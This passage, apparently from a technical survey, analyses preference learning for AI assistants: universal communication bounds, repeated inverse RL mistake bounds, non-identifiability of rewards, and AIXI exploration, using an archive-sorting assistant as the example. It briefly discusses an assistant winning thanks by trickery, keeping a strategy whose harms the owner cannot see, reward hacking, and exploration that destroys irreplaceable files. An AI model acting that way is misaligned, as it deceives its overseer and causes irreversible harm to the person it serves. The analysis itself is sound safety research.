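If the user knows almost nothing about the server, its list has to contain every program that might work. There are 2^ℓ strings of ℓ bits, so each extra bit in the description of the right strategy can double the number of strategies listed before it. The number of failures can therefore grow exponentially with the length of that description. Unlike an observation in majority voting, each failure tests only the strategy the user just ran.

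Goldreich and colleagues prove that no method can avoid this overhead in general. Suppose that servers ignore every message unless it begins with a secret password of ℓ bits, and that the user can't make any progress without the server. After *m* rounds, the user has found a randomly chosen password with probability at most *m*/2^ℓ. Until then, every round fails and looks the same. If the referee judges every round, then for some password the user's expected number of failures is at least 2^(ℓ−2), which is 262,144 for a 20-bit password. If the referee may postpone its verdicts, the bound is lower, at 2^((ℓ−3)/2).

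Each of these servers is easy to use for someone who knows its password, but a user who must be ready for all of them is inefficient. Juba concludes that a more efficient user needs some knowledge of what the server expects.

That knowledge could come from shared expectations. Juba describes work with Sudan in which the server's designer has a typical population of users in mind, and most of those users succeed quickly. A user can then draw strategies at random from its own idea of that population. If its idea is close to the designer's, it does about as well as a typical member of the population, apart from a moderate overhead. This model seems promising for human principals, since people usually phrase requests so that other people will understand them. However, the method is designed for single finite jobs and doesn't limit the number of errors over an endless series of jobs.

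Juba and Vempala, in *Semantic Communication for Simple Goals is Equivalent to On-line Learning*, show why something like a shared expectation is necessary. Suppose that, whatever distribution the user draws its strategies from, there is some server with which a random strategy has at most a chance ε of getting out of a bad situation in the time allowed. Then for any planned sequence of strategies, there is a server that requires at least

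$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon(1+1/\delta)}$$

attempts before the user has a chance δ of getting out. If ε is one in a thousand, for example, an even chance takes at least 333 attempts.

### Simple goals and online learning

Goldreich and colleagues conjectured that a universal user could be much more efficient if the class of strategies was simple enough. Juba and Vempala confirmed this in 2011 by showing that for one kind of goal the problem is the same as online learning with a mistake bound.

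Their result covers goals in which each session lasts one round. The user receives a message, sends a reply and learns in the next round whether sensing indicates success. A strategy is a fixed rule that assigns a reply to every possible message, with no memory of earlier sessions. The universal user knows which class of rules to consider and sees the sensing results, but has no other information about the goal.

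Suppose first that someone has a learning algorithm that makes at most *m* mistakes on this class of rules. To turn it into a universal user, they give it each incoming message as a question, send its prediction as the reply and pass on the verdict of sensing. Some rule in the class would always get a positive verdict, so a negative verdict means that the algorithm's reply differed from that rule's. A positive verdict doesn't show that the two replies matched, because other replies may also get one. Juba and Vempala therefore use a *conservative* learner, which changes nothing after a positive verdict. It receives at most *m* negative verdicts, and the definition of safety allows one more failure to go unreported, so the user fails at most *m* + 1 times.

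The translation also works in the other direction. Given any rule to learn and any sequence of questions, Juba and Vempala construct a goal that the user achieves in each session by giving the rule's answer. The server only passes on messages, and sensing indicates whether the answer was right. Each failure by the universal user is then a mistake in the learning problem, so a user that fails at most *m* times is a learner that makes at most *m* mistakes.

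Majority voting finds the right one of the archive's 1,024 possible rules with at most ten mistakes, so a universal assistant fails at most eleven times. An assistant that tried the rules one at a time, in a fixed order, could fail 1,023 times.

Juba and Vempala also give an efficient algorithm for rules that add up weighted evidence. For example, an assistant might score each folder on features such as age, size and number of handwritten notes, multiply each score by a weight, and keep the folder if the total reaches a threshold. Each mistake rules out every combination of weights on one side of a plane, and the algorithm chooses its next weights from the region that remains. With the best search methods they cite, the limit on mistakes grows roughly as *n*²(*b* + log *n*) for *n* features and weights of about *b* bits. For ten features and *b* = 8, that expression is around a thousand,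 before a constant factor, while there are about 10^33 possible rules.

The equivalence also carries over negative results. Suppose there are |*Y*| possible replies, and any of them might be the right one for any message. Juba and Vempala prove that every user strategy then makes at least |*Y*|/2 errors in the worst case, and at least |*Y*|/3 with probability one half or more. An assistant that has to put each file in one of 50 drawers, without knowing which drawer is right for which file, should therefore expect at least 25 errors with some owners.

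The user can make many more errors when a reply has many parts. In one example, each message and each reply is a list of *n* bits, and the rule computes each bit of the reply by adding up certain bits of the message (an even total gives 0, an odd total gives 1). If sensing indicates only whether the reply was right or wrong, a user may make about 2^(n−1) errors, which is more than 524,000 for *n* = 20. If sensing also identifies one wrong bit, the user can find the rule with at most *n*² errors, or 400 for *n* = 20. Similarly, an owner who says "wrong year" when she finds a misfiled letter gives far more useful feedback than one who says only "wrong".

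Even when there are only two possible replies, most natural classes of yes-or-no rules have no efficient universal user under standard cryptographic assumptions. Voting might still keep mistakes low, but no computer could carry out the vote in a reasonable time. Goals that take many rounds are also largely outside the result. Juba later judged that very little can be learned from success-or-failure feedback alone, and that practical systems will probably need richer signals such as "off by x".

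### The archive owner as the unknown partner

These papers are about machines with incompatible protocols, and none applies the theory to human preferences. The application below extends their work. Each candidate strategy serves one preference hypothesis, and the owner's reaction provides the sensing.

| In the theory | Printing | The archive |
|---|---|---|
| User | Computer | Assistant |
| Server | Printer | Owner, who answers and complains |
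| World | Documents and printed pages | Files |
| Referee's test | Are the pages right? | Is the archive as she wants it? |
| Candidate strategies | File formats | Ways of sorting, one for each preference hypothesis |
| Sensing | Checking the printed page | Her reaction |

The referee needs an adjustment because the theory assumes that everyone knows what counts as success and only the server is unfamiliar, whereas the assistant doesn't know what the owner would count as success. We can solve this by supposing that the owner sends her preferences to the world, where the referee can read them but the assistant can't. "Leave the archive as she wants it" is then the same goal for every possible owner. Juba and Vempala use a similar setup in their proof about large sets of replies, where each server has a hidden rule and sends the world a message saying whether the user followed it.

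The referee has to go by her preferences and not by her thanks, which the assistant could obtain by trickery.

In a favourable case, she looks at every folder, sees at once whether the assistant made the right choice, and can restore anything it shouldn't have deleted. With the 1,024 rules from before, the assistant is then guaranteed to fail no more than eleven times, however many folders she has. She doesn't need to explain her preferences or answer any questions, only to complain when something is wrong. But she has to look at every folder, which may take up the evenings she wanted to save.

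### If no strategy on the list works

The guarantee requires at least one strategy on the list to serve her well. This is a weaker form of realizability than the usual one, because the hypothesis behind the strategy doesn't have to be true. An assistant that mistakes her dislike of duplicates for a dislike of large files can keep its strategy until the home videos reveal the difference. The theory therefore guarantees that the assistant will eventually serve her well, but not that it will know what she wants.

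If the partner cares about privacy and no strategy on the list allows for it, the assistant will try every strategy without success, and it will keep failing forever if it restarts the list. It still has an advantage over a Bayesian agent, which may settle on the least bad of its wrong hypotheses. Safe sensing keeps indicating to the assistant that its current strategy has failed, and a designer who sees the assistant reach the end of the list has good reason to suspect that something is missing.

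The owner must also stop complaining once the assistant gets things right. If she complains about every change to her archive, sensing will not report success for any strategy, and the assistant will abandon even the right one. Goldreich and colleagues allow for a limited number of false alarms by having the user (here, the assistant) switch only after more than $B_j$ reports of failure. This tolerance raises the limit on failures. If every $B_j$ is 5 and the tenth strategy is the right one, their proof gives a limit of 725 failures, compared with 190 for a user that switches at the first report after the grace period.

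### If she notices late, or never

Suppose the assistant sorts 20 folders a day, and the owner notices a missing scan about 90 days after it disappears. By then the assistant has sorted 1,800 folders with the same strategy. The grace period also has to be at least 90 days, because complaints about the previous strategy keep arriving for that long and could otherwise make the assistant abandon a good one. With nine bad strategies ahead of the right one, the search takes 810 days and 16,200 folders. The number of failures is still finite, as the theorem guarantees, but the assistant would finish an archive of 10,000 folders before it reached the right strategy.

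Goldreich and colleagues discuss a goal on which the referee's verdict reaches the user after a very long delay. A user that relies on the verdict may fail about once for every round of the delay, whereas a user with a faster sensing signal can fail far fewer times. The assistant could try to create such a signal by showing the owner a list of proposed or recent deletions every evening. This would help only if she read the list and could recognise a precious letter from its file name.

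If she never notices the loss, her silence is equivalent to the sensor that always reports success, so sensing is no longer safe and the theorem doesn't apply. The assistant may purge letters for years, receive no complaints and have no reason to change.

Sensing that detects some failures but misses others may be more dangerous than sensing that detects none. The user would notice a cluttered disk the same day, but she might never notice that an old letter was missing. Suppose the assistant starts by keeping everything. She complains about the clutter, so it switches to deleting the scans she opens least often. Her complaints stop, so the assistant keeps this strategy. It has done exactly what the construction requires, but she can't see the harm the strategy does. A longer list of strategies would make this outcome more likely, because the assistant rejects any strategy with visible faults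 but can keep one whose faults are hidden.

Permanent deletion also makes it unclear whether the goal is forgiving. If the referee requires only that failures eventually stop, losing her father's letters counts as one failed session, and an assistant that never makes another mistake has achieved the goal, though she would probably disagree. If the referee rejects any history in which the letters are lost, the goal isn't forgiving, because no later action can turn that history into a success. No owner then counts as helpful either, because the definition of helpfulness requires success from every starting state, including one in which the letters are already gone. The theorem therefore applies to no one.

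For goals that consist of a single job, Goldreich and colleagues exclude starting states that are already "doomed", but they no longer allow any delay in sensing, so the user has to know whether it will succeed before the job ends. In the archive, the owner would have to review a proposal before each irreversible purge.

A recycle bin would let her react later. If deleted files stay in the bin for 30 days, she can undo a wrong purge and the assistant can learn from her complaints, as long as she notices within that time. An owner who takes 90 days to notice a missing letter could no longer recover it.

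## Mistake bounds for learning a human's reward function

An owner who finds her father's letter in the recycle bin can put it back and sort the rest of the folder herself, instead of just complaining. The assistant can then work out which preferences would have led her to sort it that way. Inferring preferences from behaviour like this is called *inverse reinforcement learning*, and assistance games were meant to improve on it. Her behaviour is usually the best choice under many different reward functions. For example, a reward of zero for everything fits whatever she does, because it makes every way of sorting the folder equally good.

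Amin, Jiang and Singh's *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) sets a more modest target. Its agent performs a series of tasks for the same person, and the paper counts how often the agent serves her badly, whether or not it learns her exact reward function.

### Learning only from surprises

Each task has a reward *R* that the agent knows, and the person adds a hidden reward θ* that stays the same across tasks. For a self-driving car, *R* might reward parallel parking, while θ* covers courtesy, such as not boxing in neighbouring cars. In the archive, *R* might reward freeing ten gigabytes, while θ* covers what the owner would hate to lose. She can't tell the assistant θ* directly, but she can judge its work and show it what she would have done.

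For each task, the agent proposes a policy. The human says nothing unless the policy falls short of her best one by more than a tolerance ε. In that case the agent has made a mistake, and she demonstrates the best policy.

Amin and colleagues describe each option by a list of *d* numbers, *x*. The option's value to the human is the weighted sum (θ* + *R*)·*x*. In a task with many steps, an option is a whole policy, and the numbers are the shares of time the policy spends in each state, with less weight on later steps. The mistake bound depends only on *d*, even if there are far too many policies to list.

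### How a correction cuts the set of possible rewards

Suppose the owner cares about two things in a folder, handwriting (true weight 0.9) and tidiness (true weight 0.5). The disk has plenty of room for now, so *R* is zero. Keeping a folder of letters scores 0.5 for handwriting and −0.5 for tidiness, so it is worth 0.45 − 0.25 = 0.20 to her. Purging scores 0 on both.

The assistant knows only that each weight lies between −1 and 1, so the possible pairs fill a square on a graph with one axis per weight. The algorithm draws the smallest ellipse that contains them, at first a circle, and acts as if the weights at its centre were correct. Both of those weights are 0, so keeping and purging look equally good, and the assistant happens to purge.

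She restores the letters. This shows that handwriting matters more to her than tidiness, so the assistant discards the half of the circle where tidiness has the larger weight. It draws the smallest ellipse around the remaining half and moves to its centre. The ellipse has 23 per cent less area than the circle.

Its new weights are 0.33 for handwriting and −0.33 for tidiness, as if she liked clutter. It therefore keeps a folder of receipts that scores 0.1 for handwriting and −0.3 for tidiness, and she loses 0.06. If ε is 0.05, this is another mistake.

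| Corrections so far | Weight on handwriting | Weight on tidiness | Letters | Receipts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | −0.33 | keeps (right) | keeps (wrong) |
| 2 | 0.42 | 0.09 | keeps (right) | keeps (wrong) |
| 3 | 0.47 | 0.37 | keeps (right) | purges (right) |
| True weights | 0.90 | 0.50 | keep | purge |

The assistant makes the same mistake with the receipts twice because the algorithm discards fewer weights than her correction justifies. The algorithm always cuts through the centre of the ellipse because this removes a predictable share of the volume.

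The true weights always survive the cut. The assistant chose *x* because, under the weights *c* at the centre, it looked at least as good as the owner's choice *x*\*. Under her true weights, *x*\* is better by more than ε. Combining the two facts gives

$$(\theta^*-c)\cdot(x^*-x)>\varepsilon,$$

which puts θ* on the side that the algorithm keeps. Any weights on the other side differ from hers by at least ε/2 in some entry, so no cut ever touches a small region around the truth. Each mistake shrinks the ellipse (in more dimensions, an ellipsoid) by a factor of at least $e^{1/(2(d+1))}$, and it can never become smaller than that region. Amin and colleagues conclude that the number of mistakes is at most

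$$2d(d+1)\ln\frac{4\sqrt d}{\varepsilon},$$

or $O(d^2\log(d/\varepsilon))$. With ε = 0.05, the limit is 56 mistakes for two features and 1,217 for ten. It holds for any number of folders in any order, even if someone chooses them to cause mistakes.

### Low loss without the right weights

After three corrections, the assistant handles both folders correctly, although its weights are still far from the true ones. If every later folder resembles these two, it will make no more mistakes but will never learn the true weights. Amin and colleagues give the extreme case, in which the same task repeats forever. The agent needs only one demonstration, which it can copy from then on, even though infinitely many reward functions fit that demonstration.

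The bound limits the number of mistakes but doesn't directly limit total loss, because losses below ε don't count as mistakes and can recur on every task. With ε = 0.05, these small losses could add up to 500 over 10,000 folders. A smaller ε reduces that total, and the limit on mistakes grows only with the logarithm of 1/ε. With ε = 0.0001, the small losses over the same folders add up to at most 1, while the limit on mistakes for ten features rises from 1,217 to 2,584.

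The size of each mistake is also limited. The assistant knows *R*, so it can lose value only through errors in its weights, and its loss on a task is at most twice its largest error. If its estimates stay between −1 and 1, the loss is at most 4 per task, and total loss then grows only with the logarithm of the number of tasks. However, a single loss of 4 might mean the owner loses her father's letters, and the logarithmic bound would require her to notice every loss larger than a ten-thousandth of a unit.

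### When the agent can choose the tasks

Amin and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can avoid all mistakes. In their worst case, the right choice in each task depends on whether one of the hidden weights is above or below a threshold. The threshold is in the middle of the values still possible, so any agent errs about half the time. A round of *d* such tasks causes about *d*/2 mistakes and halves the uncertainty about every weight. The expected number of mistakes is therefore at least proportional to *d* log(1/ε). For ten features and a tolerance of 0.05, that is roughly 25, far below the guaranteed maximum of 1,217. The upper bound contains an extra factor of about *d*, and the paper doesn't establish where between the two bounds the true minimum lies.

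An agent that can invent its own tasks does much better and also learns the actual weights. Suppose the assistant asks the owner to imagine that keeping each kind of file carried a penalty of 0.5, and to show which kinds she would still keep. Every kind she keeps must be worth at least 0.5 to her. The assistant then adjusts each penalty to the middle of the remaining range and asks again. This binary search runs on all the weights at once, so finding them to within ε takes a number of demonstrations proportional to log(1/ε), however many weights there are. Five demonstrations are enough to find every weight to within 0.05. But each demonstration covers every kind of file, so with ten kinds she still makes 50 decisions about hypothetical penalties.

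The penalties also set a scale for the hidden reward θ*. Doubling a person's whole reward function normally changes none of her choices, which makes it hard to put two preference hypotheses on one scale. Here, doubling θ* while *R* stays fixed would change which files she keeps. Amin and colleagues prove that two hidden rewards lead to the same best behaviour in every possible task only if they differ by the same constant in every state, and adding such a constant does not change the best behaviour.

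An agent may also control the known reward but not the options. It can then learn only about how the options differ. If every folder that contains handwriting is also untidy to the same degree, no choice between folders will show the weight on handwriting separately from the weight on untidiness.

### What she has to be able to do

The theorem requires the owner to judge a whole policy, which is hard because she normally sees only one run of it, and a good policy can have an unlucky run. Amin and colleagues therefore give a second version, in which she objects to a single bad step and continues the task herself from that point. She can't start again from the beginning, because she might then never reach the situation in which the agent went wrong.

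One run is weak evidence about a policy, so this version waits for a batch of mistakes before it changes its estimate. With ten states, ε = 0.05 and a 5 per cent chance that the guarantee fails, the formula gives a batch of 136. The owner's first 135 corrections therefore have no effect, and she will probably switch the assistant off before the estimate changes. The limit on the total number of mistakes now also grows with 1/ε², so reducing the tolerance raises it sharply.

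She must also notice when the work is bad, as before. Amin and colleagues argue that a failure she doesn't notice shouldn't count as a mistake, but this is hard to accept when the failure is a missing letter.

The bound also requires her demonstrations to be correct. If she restored the wrong folder after the assistant's first purge, the algorithm would keep the wrong half of the circle. The new ellipse would then leave out her true weights, and the algorithm has no step designed to recover them. The bound also doesn't apply if she cares about something that none of the *d* features describes, just as an obedience rule fails when the robot's model lacks a feature.

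### Many rewards for the same behaviour

*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) notes that inverse reinforcement learning can't recover the exact reward function, citing Ng and Russell (2000) and later work on the problem, including a paper by Skalse and others on partial identifiability. Some of the ambiguity, such as a constant added to every reward, does little harm. Some of it goes away when the agent watches the same person in different situations, which is how the imagined penalties work.

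Observing a person in more situations doesn't help us learn her reward function if she makes systematic errors. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person by a reward function and a *planner*, which turns the reward function into behaviour and includes all her biases. An observer sees only the behaviour. They assume the observer knows exactly what she would do in every state, so that the evidence is not in doubt.

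Suppose the owner always keeps both her father's letters and old shop catalogues. At least four explanations fit.

| What she wants | How she chooses | What the assistant should do |
|---|---|---|
| Letters and catalogues | Picks the best option | Keep both |
| Nothing in particular | Keeps things whatever she wants | Either |
| To be rid of both | Always picks the worst option | Purge both |
| Letters but not catalogues | Picks well, but puts off throwing things away | Keep the letters, purge the catalogues |

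Most people would find the last explanation the most plausible, but all four predict the same behaviour, so watching her for longer won't change their relative probabilities. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that every reward function fits every behaviour when paired with a suitable planner. So whatever policy the assistant adopts, its regret is at least half of the worst possible under some reward function that fits her behaviour. Turner reached a similar figure for an agent that can't learn at all.

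Scientists usually deal with such problems by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by program length, as Hutter does, and argue that this favours the wrong rows of the table. Any explanation must contain enough information to generate her behaviour. The first three rows contain almost nothing else, because a few lines of code can turn a record of her behaviour into "she wants exactly what she does" or "she wants the opposite". They are therefore about as short as any explanation can be. The last row must also describe when she procrastinates and how badly. Even if that description were short, simplicity couldn't separate any explanation from its mirror image, in which she has the opposite wants and pursues them in the opposite way, because the two differ in length by only a couple of minus signs.

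Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the sensible explanation is longer, and they support this with evidence that human biases are intricate. They concede that program length depends on the programming language. Someone could design a strange language in which the sensible explanation is the single symbol 0.

*Strong implication of preference uncertainty* gives a reason why this ambiguity is a problem for learning preferences but not for physics. Physicists divide what they observe into laws and starting conditions, and absurd divisions could also be short. But if two physical theories make identical predictions, their relative probability doesn't matter in practice, because either theory will do. An assistant choosing between two accounts of the owner's preferences has to act on one of them, and that one may call for deleting something the other would keep.

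### How much to assume about her errors

Armstrong and Mindermann leave open the possibility of learning a human's reward function. People often agree when they judge each other's wishes and weaknesses, so they must share assumptions beyond simplicity that they didn't get from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions* and hope that a few of them, together with enough data, would determine the rest.

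If the assistant in the archive assumed that the owner picks the better option more often than the worse one, it could rule out the third row. But it would also rule out the fourth, because she always keeps the catalogues and the assistant would conclude that she wants them. If it also assumed that what she says after some thought counts for more than what she leaves undone, it could use her remark "I really must throw those out" to correct that conclusion. Neither assumption requires a full theory of her psychology, but they might still be wrong about her, and her behaviour alone can't show whether they are.

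The mistake bound for repeated tasks also rests on the normative assumption that her demonstrations are optimal. If she puts off deleting things even when she demonstrates, an assistant that makes no further mistakes, as judged by her demonstrations, will fill her disk with catalogues.

### When she is still finding out what she wants

Abdel Sadek and colleagues study an assistant that watches a person and tries to infer the reward she is still learning to pursue. For example, an owner who has just inherited the archive may not know what she wants to keep. She deletes some photographs, misses them, and handles the next box differently. The assistant sees her choices, but only she finds out how good each one was.

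They model her in two ways. In one, she is a *no-regret learner*, and *f*(*T*) is the limit on her total shortfall after *T* choices. In the other, she is a *Boltzmann learner*, who chooses each action with a probability proportional to

$$e^{\beta\hat R_t(a)},$$

where $\hat R_t(a)$ is her current estimate of the action's reward and a larger β means fewer careless choices. Her estimates approach the truth over time, but she goes on choosing inferior options now and then.

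If the human is a no-regret learner, the assistant can predict that her best option is the one she chose last. When there is only one kind of decision and rewards lie between 0 and 1, acting on this prediction loses at most 1 + *f*(*T*) in total, where *f*(*T*) is her own shortfall over *T* choices. If her shortfall over 10,000 choices is 100, the assistant's is at most 101. With several kinds of decision, the assistant remembers her last choice for each, and the bound becomes the number of kinds plus *f*(*T*).

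But the assistant can't learn how much she values the other options. Suppose she keeps everything from the first day. She has no regret if keeping is worth 1 and purging 0, and none if both are worth one half. Her behaviour is the same in both cases, so whatever the assistant predicts, its total error about her rewards grows in proportion to *T* in at least one of them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues state the same negative result for predicting how a Boltzmann chooser with her rewards would behave. This matters when her favourite option is unavailable. If the disk fails and the assistant can rescue only one of two folders, knowing that she would have kept both doesn't help it choose between them.

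A Boltzmann learner reveals more, because how often she makes the inferior choice shows how close the alternatives are in value. If β is 1 and she keeps 73 per cent of a certain kind of file and purges the rest, the assistant can infer that keeping is worth ln(0.73/0.27) ≈ 1 more than purging. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the total error of this method grows only as fast as the square root of *T*, apart from a logarithmic factor, if her errors shrink at a similar rate.

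The guarantee applies only once she has tried every option, and it contains a factor of 1/κ, where κ is the probability of her rarest choice. In the example, the bound on the error after 10,000 choices is still about 0.4, which is large relative to a difference of 1. If she purged only one file in a thousand, the bound would exceed 100, too large to be useful. Unfortunately, the choices people make least often include many that they can't undo.

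The assistant must also know β. If it assumes β is 2 when it is really 1, it will infer half the real difference in reward between options, because a careful person with a mild preference behaves just like a careless person with a strong one. This is Armstrong and Mindermann's problem with β in place of the whole planner. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that the Boltzmann model doesn't capture human limitations well, since a perfect Boltzmann chooser would have to know the value of every option exactly. They conjecture, but don't prove, guarantees for this learner on finding the best option and predicting the person's behaviour.

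### Agreeing on many objectives

*Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026) covers larger cases than one owner with ten features. It analyzes how much *N* parties, both people and machines, must communicate to agree on *M* objectives. Each objective assigns a score between 0 and 1 to each of *D* possible states, and the parties may start with different beliefs about which state is the true one. They exchange messages until, for every objective, their expected scores differ by at most ε with high probability. Nayebi assumes that the parties reason perfectly and that no messages are lost, so any difficulty comes from the problem itself.

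Nayebi proves that in the worst case any method needs a number of bits at least proportional to

$$MN^2\log(1/\varepsilon).$$

For the owner, her assistant, ten objectives and ε = 0.05, the expression is about 170 bits, less than a short sentence of text. With a thousand objectives, it would be about 17,000 bits. Replacing the owner with a family of four would multiply either figure by more than six.

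Stronger bounds apply to narrower classes of methods. Suppose the parties' initial beliefs differ by a distance ν. If the discussion doesn't push their beliefs further apart than a set fraction of ν, the logarithm becomes ν + log(1/ε). If they first work out a common set of initial beliefs, and each message shifts those beliefs only moderately, it becomes *D*ν + log(1/ε). With 1,000 states and ν = 0.5, the ten objectives then take about 20,000 bits instead of 170. Nayebi also gives a procedure that always reaches agreement, so these bounds limit only how quickly the parties can agree.

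For parties with limited computing power, Nayebi calculates that one procedure could take vastly more steps than there are atoms in the universe, even for two parties and one objective. This is an upper bound for that procedure, and a better one might need far fewer steps. A separate lower bound is more informative. If the parties learn about each other's beliefs by drawing samples, and those beliefs differ only about a very rare state, the number of samples they need can grow exponentially with *D*. Nayebi infers that "reward hacking is globally inevitable", but a worst-case theorem about sampling can't support a claim that strong. Nayebi's practical advice is easier to accept, which is to agree on a small set of values and focus on the states where a mistake would be most dangerous.

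Nayebi's general bound looks much like the lower bound for repeated tasks, where the mistakes grow as *d* log(1/ε). Estimating a number to within ε takes about log(1/ε) yes-or-no answers, and both bounds count these answers separately for each number. But Nayebi's parties have to agree on all *M* objectives, whereas an assistant that learns from corrections never has to learn a weight that doesn't affect how it sorts the folders. If the owner has a thousand opinions about photographs but the archive is full of tax receipts, the assistant may need only a few corrections.

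## Why bounded loss does not rule out irreversible harm

An assistant that needs only a few corrections can still do lasting damage before it gets them. Suppose it sorts a million folders and makes ten mistakes. It keeps junk nine times, losing the owner 8 points each, and permanently deletes her father's letters once, losing her 28. Its total regret is 100 points, or 0.0001 per folder. Scoring the loss of the letters at 28,000 points instead of 28 would raise the average to only 0.028.

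Small risks also add up. The assistant that had a 99.9 per cent chance of getting through each folder safely had only a 37 per cent chance of getting through a thousand. An assistant's risk should fall with practice, but its chance of avoiding harm over the long run depends heavily on how fast. The table shows each assistant's chance of having destroyed nothing precious, given a starting risk of about one in a thousand.

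| Risk in the *n*-th folder | After 1,000 folders | After 10,000 | After 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1/1,000 | 37% | 0.005% | practically 0 |
| 1/(999 + *n*) | 50% | 9% | 0.1% |
| 1/(31 + *n*)² | 97% | 97% | 97% |

In the last two rows the average risk per folder shrinks towards zero, as a no-regret guarantee requires. Yet the second assistant will almost certainly destroy something precious eventually, and the third probably never will. In their work on avoiding catastrophe, Plaut and colleagues therefore require the total risk to approach the mentor's as the number of rounds grows, which is much stricter than requiring the average to fall.

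### Acting without seeing the alternatives

Solomonoff's mixture can check every hypothesis against every observation, because its predictions don't affect what happens next. In 2000 Hutter extended the mixture to an agent that acts, called AIXI. Each hypothesis ν is now an environment that responds to actions *a* with percepts *e*, which are observations and rewards between 0 and 1:

$$\xi(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t})=\sum_\nu w_\nu\,\nu(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t}).$$

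*A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) defines AIXI as the policy that is optimal in this mixture. At each step, AIXI takes the action with the highest expected future reward, with each environment weighted by its current probability.

AIXI keeps only part of the predictor's guarantee. Leike and Hutter (2015) explain in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that AIXI learns to predict the results of its own actions with few errors, but generally not those of actions it never takes.

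Suppose the archive software has a "consolidate" button that nobody has pressed. In one possible environment, pressing it makes every letter permanently searchable. In another, it flattens the scans and permanently erases the pencilled notes. Everything that happens before someone presses the button is equally probable in both environments, so by Bayes' rule their relative odds stay the same, and the assistant could sort folders for thirty years without learning anything about the button.

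Suppose pressing a button permanently changes the value of a day's work from 0.5 to either 1 or 0. An assistant that maximises expected reward presses it if the prior probability of the good outcome is above one half. An assistant that starts at 0.6 presses at once, and one that starts at 0.4 never does. If the button is bad, the first loses 0.5 a day for ever, and if it is good, the second does. Kosoy's pair of environments, in which one action is safe and the other leads to a trap, has the same structure. Plaut and colleagues call this the "Heaven or Hell" problem. They sort the known ways around it into three groups: those that assume the agent can recover from every error, those that tell it in advance what is safe, and those that let it ask someone.

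Value learners face the same problem when two preference hypotheses predict the same replies from the owner until the letters are gone.

### A prior that evidence can't correct

Orseau proved in 2010 that AIXI does not learn to act optimally in every computable environment. Leike and Hutter showed how badly a prior can distort its behaviour. For any computable policy, such as "keep everything", they construct an environment that behaves like the ordinary mixture as long as the agent follows the policy, and gives zero reward for ever once it deviates. They call a prior that puts most of its weight on this environment *dogmatic*.

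With Leike and Hutter's construction set to a threshold of 0.01, the agent's prior gives the punishing environment a probability of about 99 per cent. Following the policy never tests whether deviating would be punished, so the probability stays there. The agent expects at most 0.0099 from deviating, so it will stick to the policy as long as it expects more than 0.01 from it, even if something else would earn 0.9. In one of their examples, an agent predicting bits gets one in three right, which is worse than tossing a coin, but its prior keeps it from changing.

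Such a prior would barely affect a predictor. This one gives each ordinary hypothesis 1/200 of its former weight, which raises the $\log_2(1/w)$ bound on prediction mistakes by less than eight.

Leike and Hutter regard these priors as unnatural and would like a principled way to exclude them, but nobody has found one. The obvious proposal, to allow only priors that are easy to translate into some standard one, leaves open which prior should be the standard. An agent that cares only about its next reward is immune to these priors because later punishment can't deter it, but it would be useless for looking after an archive.

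AIXI has one optimality property under every prior: no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. But Leike and Hutter prove that every policy has this property when the class contains all computable environments, so an assistant that purges everything has it too. This is because, for any policy, there is an environment that rewards exactly what that policy does and penalizes all others.

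An assistant with a sensible prior can still stop exploring too early. We can adapt an example from *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) to the archive. Sorting by hand is worth 0.5 a day. A tagging program is worth 0 a day until an update fixes it and 1 a day afterwards. The assistant doesn't know when the update will come, and assigns probability one half to it never coming. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the program on the first day is worth at least 0.5875, so the assistant tries it. If it tries again on day 100 and the program still fails, that probability rises to 102/103. A further attempt is then worth at most about 0.46, so the assistant never makes one, and the owner gets nothing from an update that arrives on day 200.

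### Agents that keep exploring

The usual remedy is to make the agent explore more than its own expected reward justifies. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) still recommends it for AIXI's failures. The aim is *asymptotic optimality*. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment ν in the class,

$$V_\nu^*(h_{<t})-V_\nu^\pi(h_{<t})\to 0\quad\text{with probability 1,}$$

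where $V_\nu^\pi(h_{<t})$ is the future value of its policy after the history so far and $V_\nu^*(h_{<t})$ is the best future value still available. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the average of this gap over time goes to zero. A weakly optimal assistant may go on trying a bad option for ever, as long as the attempts become rare enough.

Both definitions measure from wherever the agent has ended up, so an assistant that has flattened the scans can still pass.

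| Agent | How it explores | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Thompson sampling | Draws an environment from its posterior and acts for a while as if it were true | Weak |
| BayesExp | Explores whenever it expects to learn more than a slowly falling threshold | Weak |
| Inq | Explores at random, more often when it expects to learn more | Strong |
| AIQI | Takes a random action with a fixed probability | Strong, to within a margin ε |

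Cohen and colleagues review the first three, and Kim and Lee introduced the fourth, which predicts the rewards that follow its actions without modelling the environment. The strong guarantees need randomness, because Lattimore and Hutter proved in 2011 that no deterministic policy, including AIXI, can meet the strong standard to within any margin smaller than one quarter. In *On the Foundations of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Catt (2022) describes Inq as an agent that avoids this limit by acting partly at random.

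Such exploration is dangerous where a single action can do permanent harm. If an agent like AIQI chose randomly between keeping and purging a folder 1 per cent of the time, it would have at least a 0.5 per cent chance of purging the folder at each decision. If it reviewed the letters every day, they would have at most a 16 per cent chance of surviving the year. More selective exploration doesn't solve the problem. Leike and Hutter point out that BayesExp has to take actions that, by its own estimates, are very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous.

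### Trying everything

Cohen and colleagues prove that any agent that is asymptotically optimal in every computable environment faces this danger, whatever method it uses to explore. The theorem assumes that no course of action in the true environment has a value that approaches the maximum (the "No Heaven" assumption).

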